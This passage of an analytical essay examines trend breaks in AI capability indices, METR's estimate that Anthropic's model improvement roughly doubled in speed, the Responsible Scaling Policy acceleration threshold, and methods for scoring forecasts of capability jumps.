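| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
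| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The slopes before the break are nearly the same. The slopes after it differ because Mythos Preview came out only 61 days, or a sixth of a year, after Opus 4.6. Each point of error in Mythos Preview's score therefore changes the slope between the two models by 6 points a year and the ratio by nearly 0.4. When the break is at Opus 4.5, the later segment covers about four and a half months and includes Opus 4.6 as well, so the same error has less than half the effect.

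Anthropic's slope of 67.4 points a year implies a rise of about 11 points over 61 days. But in the card for Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview is only about 8 points above where the line stood when Opus 4.6 came out, which would give a slope of 48 points a year and a ratio of 3.6. Anthropic may have refitted the index or used different dates.

The choice of date affects the slope even more. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. If that version was as good as the final one, using this date would give a slope of about 155 points a year, but the distance from the old line would grow only from 5.8 to 7.4 points. With one record after the break, the distance is a much better measure than the slope.

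A ratio of 4.3 isn't evidence that Anthropic had begun to progress four times as fast, since a jump in level would give the same ratio. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the new slope will continue. It also refitted the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a trend break when it comes out. This is a sensible guard against false alarms, but Anthropic doesn't say in the system card how many earlier models looked like trend breaks.

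### What Opus 4.7 adds

Opus 4.7 is only 1.0 point above the old line. This suggests a one-time gain but doesn't establish it, because Opus 4.7 is probably smaller than Mythos Preview. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier, larger than Opus. Larger models usually score higher, other things being equal, so Opus 4.7 could be close to the old line even if Anthropic's largest models were improving faster.

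Opus 4.7's on-trend score is mild evidence that size mattered to Mythos Preview's lead. If the lead came from a better training method that works at every size, and Anthropic had also used that method for Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.7 should have scored well above the trend line too. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case the larger model helped keep the smaller one on trend.

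We can't tell from Opus 4.7 whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research at Anthropic, because staff had been using Mythos Preview for about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before they started. Opus 4.7 also didn't beat Mythos Preview, so it isn't added to the series of records and the slope ratio stays the same.

### The view from the public index

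The technology writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, where Mythos Preview looked less impressive. His conversion is uncertain, because at least one older model's converted score didn't match its public score. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate found Mythos Preview almost exactly on trend in a single cybersecurity test, Microsoft's CTI-REALM-50, even though the model had a large lead on Epoch AI's wider cyber index.

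A model can be far above its own company's trend but close to the industry's. Suppose a company's models usually score 4 points below the industry trend line, and its next model beats the company's trend by 6 points. That model is only 2 points above the industry line. Something like this probably happened at Anthropic. In Epoch AI's September data, no Claude model held the public record between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Mythos Preview isn't among the record-holders, and Epoch AI may have had too few public results to score it.

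Anthropic's next models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, are all between about 2 points below Epoch AI's industry trend line and 1 point above it. So until September, the public index showed little evidence that the whole frontier had sped up, though Anthropic had caught up with the frontier.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Extending the September line gives about 168 for that date, a gap of 6 points. Part of that gap comes from changes in the data and method, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 2 or 3 points over the same period. That still leaves Claude Fable 5.2 at least 3 points above the line, though this is only one record.

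### METR inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence about the period after Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data on training, computing power and headcount, and to benchmark scores of unreleased models, and they could interview about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

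METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. Globaia reports that they rose about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 points a year after it. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers the error within one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices. The lower end would mean almost no acceleration. Drawing also on the interviews and other internal data, METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

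Adding other companies' models to the analysis lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, in which case its own series includes some catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more to these benchmarks, which would have made the old frontier look too high and the later rise too small. Both explanations fit the absence of Claude models from the public records of late 2025.

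Anthropic estimated a lower ratio, 1.7, in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October.

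Including unreleased models gives a more current picture, but the comparison is fair only if METR dated old and new models the same way. Suppose a company normally releases a model two months after training ends. If an analyst dates the old models by their release and the new ones by the end of training, the new ones appear two months early. If the trend rises 15 points a year, this would make them look 2.5 points further above it than they are.

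METR lists two other reasons the ratio may be too high. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times the normal rate.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

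### One jump or a faster rate?

A large one-time gain can also raise METR's ratio. Suppose Anthropic had progressed at 15 points a year, apart from a single gain of 5.8 points in April 2026, and had set a record every two months for a year after October 2025. A bent line with its break in October 2025 would then rise about 22 points a year after the break, giving a ratio of about 1.5.

That is the lower end of METR's 95% interval, so the interval alone barely rules out a single jump the size of Mythos Preview's. But a single jump would have to be about 12 points to produce the central estimate of 1.9. If Mythos Preview did bring a one-time gain of 5.8 points, removing it from METR's estimate would still leave a lasting speed-up of about 1.5.

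The later models also support a lasting speed-up. The ratio rose when METR added the newest models, whereas after a single jump it would have drifted back towards 1 as new records followed the old slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, says that the public models alone were consistent with a "step change at Mythos" and no other change in the rate. The post expresses long-standing scepticism of that reading and takes the view that the internal models rule it out. Those models make it much less likely but don't rule it out, because the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

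Not every measure rose steadily after April. Anthropic's August risk report includes a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An analyst who saw only the first two scores would have concluded that progress had stalled.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, which weakens the case for a one-time gain from size. Anthropic could still have put its normal growth in computing power into one unusually large training run. Globaia reports that writers at the publication Scheme consider this possible and, in that case, put the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5.

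A lasting speed-up could mean that the pace doubled once and then held steady, or that each improvement helps produce the next one sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in the first case and four to five years' worth in the second. At 15 AECI points per year, that is about 30 points and 60 to 75 points respectively. METR's data aren't yet enough to distinguish the two cases, but a gap that large should be visible well before the end of 2027.

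### The twofold threshold

The answer matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The faster pace has to be sustained to meet that threshold.

Anthropic uses the AECI mainly to rule out such an acceleration. If its models aren't improving faster overall, it argues, then AI probably isn't speeding up research much. If they are, the company looks for the cause. This reasoning is sound as long as nothing else slows progress at the same time. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, which alone would have cut the pace from 15 points a year to 8, but AI tools kept it at 15. The trend would look unchanged even though AI had nearly doubled the pace. A change in slope also becomes visible only after several record scores, so the check can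 come too late.

The check showed an acceleration for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused it. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence but did not disclose the details.

The second reason is that Mythos Preview's score reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't measure what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This is correct, but it also means that the AECI can't rule out a large contribution from a new model.

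Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

The remaining reason depends on how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Experiments also need computing power, so this doesn't make progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that staff would have to be about 40 times as productive to double the overall pace. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would already make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

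The table applies both estimates to what staff reported for three generations of models. The calculations assume that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, with the exponent chosen to match each estimate.

| Model | Reported productivity gain | Pace implied by Anthropic's estimate | Pace implied by Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
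| Mythos 5 | 6 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Newest internal model, October | 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

The two columns fall on opposite sides of the threshold for both later models, so the answer depends on an assumption that nobody has measured well. The reported gains are weak evidence too. The first figure comes from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. The poll offered fixed answers and gave a gain of 1.25 times as an example, which may have influenced respondents. METR considers the later polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

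### Why the trend can't name its cause

A steeper line shows that models improved faster, but a bigger research staff, better training data or a new idea would also steepen it. Even a perfectly measured slope ratio of 2 would not show how much of the change came from AI. To find out, an analyst has to know how the other inputs changed and what AI systems did in the work.

METR guesses from Anthropic's internal data that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The dates support this, because the faster trend began in October 2025, over four months before anyone at Anthropic could use Mythos Preview for everyday work. AI helps mostly by assisting researchers, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

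Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the estimate of AI's share of the gain. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the causes multiply or add. That is just below the threshold of 2. If the overall pace has tripled, which METR would not find surprising, the same share means AI alone makes progress 2.4 to 2.6 times as fast. METR's evidence therefore doesn't clearly establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

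Anthropic faced the same difficulty in August. In its public risk report, it said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR used the numbers in that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's main indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

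METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy.

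## Scoring forecasts of capability jumps

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 was about 6 points above the trend line that Epoch AI had drawn in September. Someone who had predicted a jump for that autumn could call this a success, while someone who had predicted steady progress could attribute the gap to index revisions and luck. To avoid such a dispute, forecasters have to agree before a release on what would count as a jump and say how likely they think one is.

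### Writing a question with an answer

A forecaster can defend "there will be a jump in AI next year" after almost any outcome. A better question is whether any model released between 1 January and 30 June 2027 will score at least 4 points above trend on the general ECI.

The forecasters then need to agree on which scores to use. They could use the table Epoch AI has online on 31 August 2027, which leaves two months to test models released in late June. A real jump may never appear in the index if Epoch AI hasn't scored the model, so they also need a rule for unscored models, and the simplest is not to count them.

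Judging whether a score is "above trend" requires a defined trend line. One option is the least-squares line through the records from o1-mini to the end of 2026, extended to the new model's release date. For questions about 2026, Epoch AI has published weekly values of its own trend line, which reaches 169.9 on 31 December, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3.

The threshold should be high enough that ordinary scatter rarely crosses it. Based on the records up to GPT-5.4 Pro, chance would put the next record at least 4 points above the line about one time in 200. A threshold at the top of the 90% interval, 2.3 points above the line, is much too low for a question about six months. With four records in that period, the answer would be yes about 19% of the time even without a jump.

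Measurement error can still produce the wrong answer. If a score has a standard error of 1.9 points, a model truly 2 points above the line has a 15% chance of appearing at least 4 points above it. A model truly 6 points above the line has the same chance of appearing less than 4 points above it. The forecasters could also require the low end of the score's 90% interval to be above the line. With a 4-point threshold, this would exclude some models whose standard error is more than about 2.4 points, usually because they have few results.

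A yes answer could mean either a level jump or a trend break. A follow-up question can separate them: is the third record after the jump at least 3 points further above the old trend line than the jump itself was? After a level jump, that distance should stay about the same. If the pace doubled, it would grow by about 5.7 points by the third record, assuming the usual rate of one record every seven weeks.

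### When new estimates change the answer

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 4.0 points in an early table and by 3.1 points in a later one. A forecasting question on whether the lead was at least 3.5 points would have resolved yes with the first table and no with the second.

On the play-money prediction market Manifold, users can bet on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* by choosing score ranges, most of them 5 points wide. The question resolves according to Epoch AI's latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method or benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

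Epoch AI changed its method in November. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 2 to 3 points between September and November. A shift of 2.5 points moves a score into the next 5-point range about half the time. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is in the range from 170 to 175, but another small revision could move it out of that range.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Suppose the question had asked whether a model would score above Epoch AI's September prediction interval. The top of that interval is 173.7 for a model released on 5 November and 174.7 for one released on 26 November, so a score of 174 would count as a jump on the first date but not on the second. If Fable 5.2's score gained as much from the revisions as Astra's did, it would have been 171 or 172 on the September scale, inside the interval on either date.

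Refitting the line to the same table that supplies the new score removes most of this problem, because a revision that raises all recent scores also raises the line. But forecasters then can't know exactly where the line will be. They also need a cutoff date after which revisions no longer count, though a later revision could still show that the resolution was wrong.

### Calibration and coverage

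A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. When she forecasts numbers, about nine in ten of her 90% intervals should contain the result. Statisticians call the share that do the intervals' coverage. In the test on eight earlier ECI records, seven scores were inside their 90% intervals. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because intervals with 70% coverage would contain at least seven of the eight results in about a quarter of such tests.

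A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If one release in ten brings a jump, a forecaster who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which releases are more likely to bring one. Coverage, the share of forecast intervals that contain the actual score, is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage by giving nine intervals wide enough to contain any plausible score, such as 0 to 300, and one that is certain to miss.

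### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule grades every forecast by comparing the probability it gave with the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability she believes.

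The rules score forecasts of rare events differently. The table shows the average scores for four forecasts when the true chance of a jump is 10%.

| Stated chance of a jump | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | Minus infinity |
| 1% | 0.098 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| 20% | 0.100 | −0.36 |

Under the Brier score, giving a jump zero probability adds no more to a forecaster's expected penalty than giving it twice its true probability. Under the log score, the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the jump happens, so this score is better for identifying people who rule out jumps too confidently. However, a single bad forecast can then outweigh years of good ones.

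The log score also works for forecasts of a number. For a normal distribution it is

log score = −ln(s) − 0.92 − (actual − expected)² / (2s²)

where s is the standard deviation the forecaster stated. Suppose two forecasters expect GPT-5.5 Pro to score 159.1, the trend line's prediction in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table. The first gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points, close to the scatter of earlier records around the line. The second gives 2.5 points, which leaves more room for measurement error and for uncertainty about the line. A third agrees with the first but allows a 5% chance of a 4-point jump.

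| Actual score | First (1.1) | Second (2.5) | Third (1.1 and a possible jump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159.1 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| 161.3 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| 163.1 | −7.6 | −3.1 | −4.0 |

The actual score in that table was 161.3, so the second forecaster did better than the first, although both had a central estimate of 159.1. The difference of 0.8 means that she gave this result about 2.2 times as much probability as the first forecaster did. If the score had been 159.1, the first forecaster would have done better. The two do equally well when the score is about 1.6 points above or below 159.1.

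Overconfidence hurts a forecaster's score more here than excessive caution does. If index scores vary by 1.1 points, the first forecaster beats the second by an average of 0.4 per release, but if they vary by 2.5 points, she loses by an average of 1.3.

The third forecaster allows for jumps while still forecasting ordinary releases precisely. The 5% probability she gives to a jump adds only about 0.05 to her penalty when the index score is exactly on trend, and reduces her penalty by 3.6 when a 4-point jump occurs.

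### How little a short record proves

Suppose one forecaster thinks that 10% of releases bring a jump and another thinks that 20% do. The chance of four or fewer jumps in 20 releases is 96% if the first is right and 63% if the second is. Seeing four or fewer would therefore do little to show which forecaster is right.

The exact number of jumps is more informative. Four jumps in 20 releases are 2.4 times as likely at a jump rate of 20% as at 10%, while no jumps are about 10 times as likely at the lower rate. But an analyst would need roughly 130 releases to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction, which would take about 18 years at one record every seven weeks.

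Asking more questions about each release adds less evidence than it seems to. An unexpectedly strong model will probably beat the forecasts for coding, mathematics and the general index together, so three questions about one model are closer to one observation than to three.

### Base rates from the history of technology

Forecasters can also look at how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected historical cases to help judge whether AI progress is likely to be abrupt. It defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend predicted, and measures its size in years of progress at the past rate. If a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

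AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals more. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend. Many of the discontinuities that were not robust came from data so sparse or irregular that no new point would have been very surprising.

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. The 14 came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, because some events affected several trends. Explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong.

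About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but this is not the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of possible discontinuities and chose cases that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

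To forecast whether the next record will be a discontinuity, the share of new data points that were discontinuities is more relevant than the share of trends that contained one. On average, 1.4% of new points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities. This figure is hard to apply to the ECI because AI Impacts was looking for far larger jumps. The ECI rises about 14 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points. The total rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 is only about 48. A 4-point jump equals about three and a half months of progress, and jumps of that size could be common in AI even if hundred-year jumps almost never happen.

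The two AI cases in the study have the same limitation, since neither rules out jumps of several months or even years. The best chess program's rating had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, also produced no discontinuity of that size compared with the previous two years of results.

The frequency of jumps also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts separates product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, which is closer to a technology's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. It found discontinuities in 13 of 16 feature trends but in only two of six performance trends, and neither of those two had a large one. A general capability index is more like a performance measure. Six trends are weak evidence, but averaging many benchmarks should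 also make jumps smaller.

Several historical jumps began periods of faster progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at a temperature about 140 years ahead of trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and afterwards rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace also describes how steady progress can appear as a jump once a technology crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Scores on a benchmark that gives credit only for completing a long task could jump for the same reason.

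The choice of baseline can create or remove even a very large jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. Grace puts it only 11 to 13 years ahead of an ever-steeper curve that fits the older ships better.

The index's history gives a more relevant base rate. Of the nine ECI records tested here against earlier records, only o1-mini was at least 4 points above the line. That is a rate of 11%, with a 90% confidence interval from about 1% to 43%. An estimate of 5 to 10% per record seems reasonable. A forecast close to zero would get a very poor log score if a jump occurred.

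### How forecasts of AI progress have done

In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
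| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The OSWorld result was later corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The table doesn't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because judging that would require their full probability distributions.

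Correctly predicting the year-end score also doesn't show that a forecaster foresaw a jump. When the survey's baseline was set, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, and OpenAI's o3 then raised it to 24%. That gain accounts for more than half of the rise to the year-end score of 40.7%. A forecaster who expected steady gains all year could have given the same final number as one who expected a jump.

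The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show poor judgement. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid answer because OpenAI removed the category.

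Statistical extrapolation has done reasonably well over short periods. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation from September 2024 fell only slightly short, although they deliberately chose the least favourable start date, just as reasoning models appeared. But they made it after seeing the results, so it was a test of the method, not a real forecast.

Their real forecast is for a capability of about 4.4 units on their original scale by October 2028. Their rate of 0.55 units a year implies a frontier of about 3.3 units in October 2026, or roughly 165.5 on the public ECI scale. At the start of that month, Epoch AI's line was at 166.4 and the record was 167. After one year, the forecast was about a point below Epoch AI's line, but differences between editions could account for a gap that size.

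Scoring an expert forecast requires the date it was made as well as the number predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* uses predictions from 20 November to 20 December 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses predictions from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Between the start of the first survey and the end of the second, the ECI record rose from 153.1 to 161.7, so the second group had a much easier task when answering a question about the end of 2026.

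In the later survey, the panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier, but nobody can yet say whether the new forecasts are more accurate.

Individual forecasts can also become outdated quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in January. By early March, the forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks looked clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. At first this prediction seemed to have failed too, but a closer look showed that the outcome was less clear. A more precise question might have prevented this ambiguity.

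### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed 2025 scenario, describes how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates an overall "pace of progress" of about 0.65, where 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario.

That figure depends on how the group combines its predictions. Averaging them individually gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The group prefers to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. This is reasonable, but forecasters should choose the method before they know the results.

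The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The AI Futures Project reports that progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from its model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on its published graph, which contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph could fairly use the lower figure.

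The forecast for the end of 2026 may be impossible to grade. The same central path reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by then, far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. A resolution rule therefore also has to cover the case where the test can't measure the predicted result.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The change from the first grading doesn't reliably show how much progress sped up, because the new calculation leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and some older predictions about computing power. Using the same set of predictions both times would have given a fairer comparison.

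A pace figure based on a single scenario can't replace a Brier or log score. Those scores require probabilities, and the scenario describes one path with no probabilities for the others.

### Wrong speed or missed jump?

A forecast that is too low may have missed a jump, underestimated the speed of progress, or both. The errors in a series of forecasts help to distinguish these causes. A constant error of 3 points suggests a missed jump, while errors that grow from 3 to 6 to 9 points suggest that progress was faster than forecast.

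The arrival of reasoning models produced both kinds of error. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning rises about 6 points a year, and its line for reasoning models rises 14. In mid-September 2024, the second line was 4.7 points above the first. A forecast that extended the first line for a year would have been about 12.5 points too low by September 2025. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 of those points, and the faster rise for the other 7.8. After another year, the jump would still account for 4.7 points, but the error from the faster rise would have doubled.

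An outdated starting point can look like either mistake. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on old data, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, and actual growth from the corrected figure was about 4.8 times. The old starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36, and underestimating growth lowered it by a further factor of about 1.4. Roughly half of the error therefore came from the starting figure.

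A pace figure, which divides actual progress by predicted progress, also combines the effects of steady growth and jumps. For example, a scenario might correctly predict a steady rise of 14 points a year but miss a single 3-point jump at the start. After six months, the index has risen 10 points instead of 7, so progress seems to be 1.43 times as fast as predicted. After two years, it has risen 31 points instead of 28, and the figure has fallen to 1.11. If the index had instead risen steadily at 1.43 times the predicted rate, the figure would have stayed at 1.43.

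The August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* tries to correct for a jump in its data. In surveys, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding, and seven months later 4 times as fast. The gain above normal speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later figure reflects Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The update treats the model as if it had come out later, when the long-term trend would have reached its score, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. This correction is right if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but if it was the start of a steeper trend, 3.5 months is too long.
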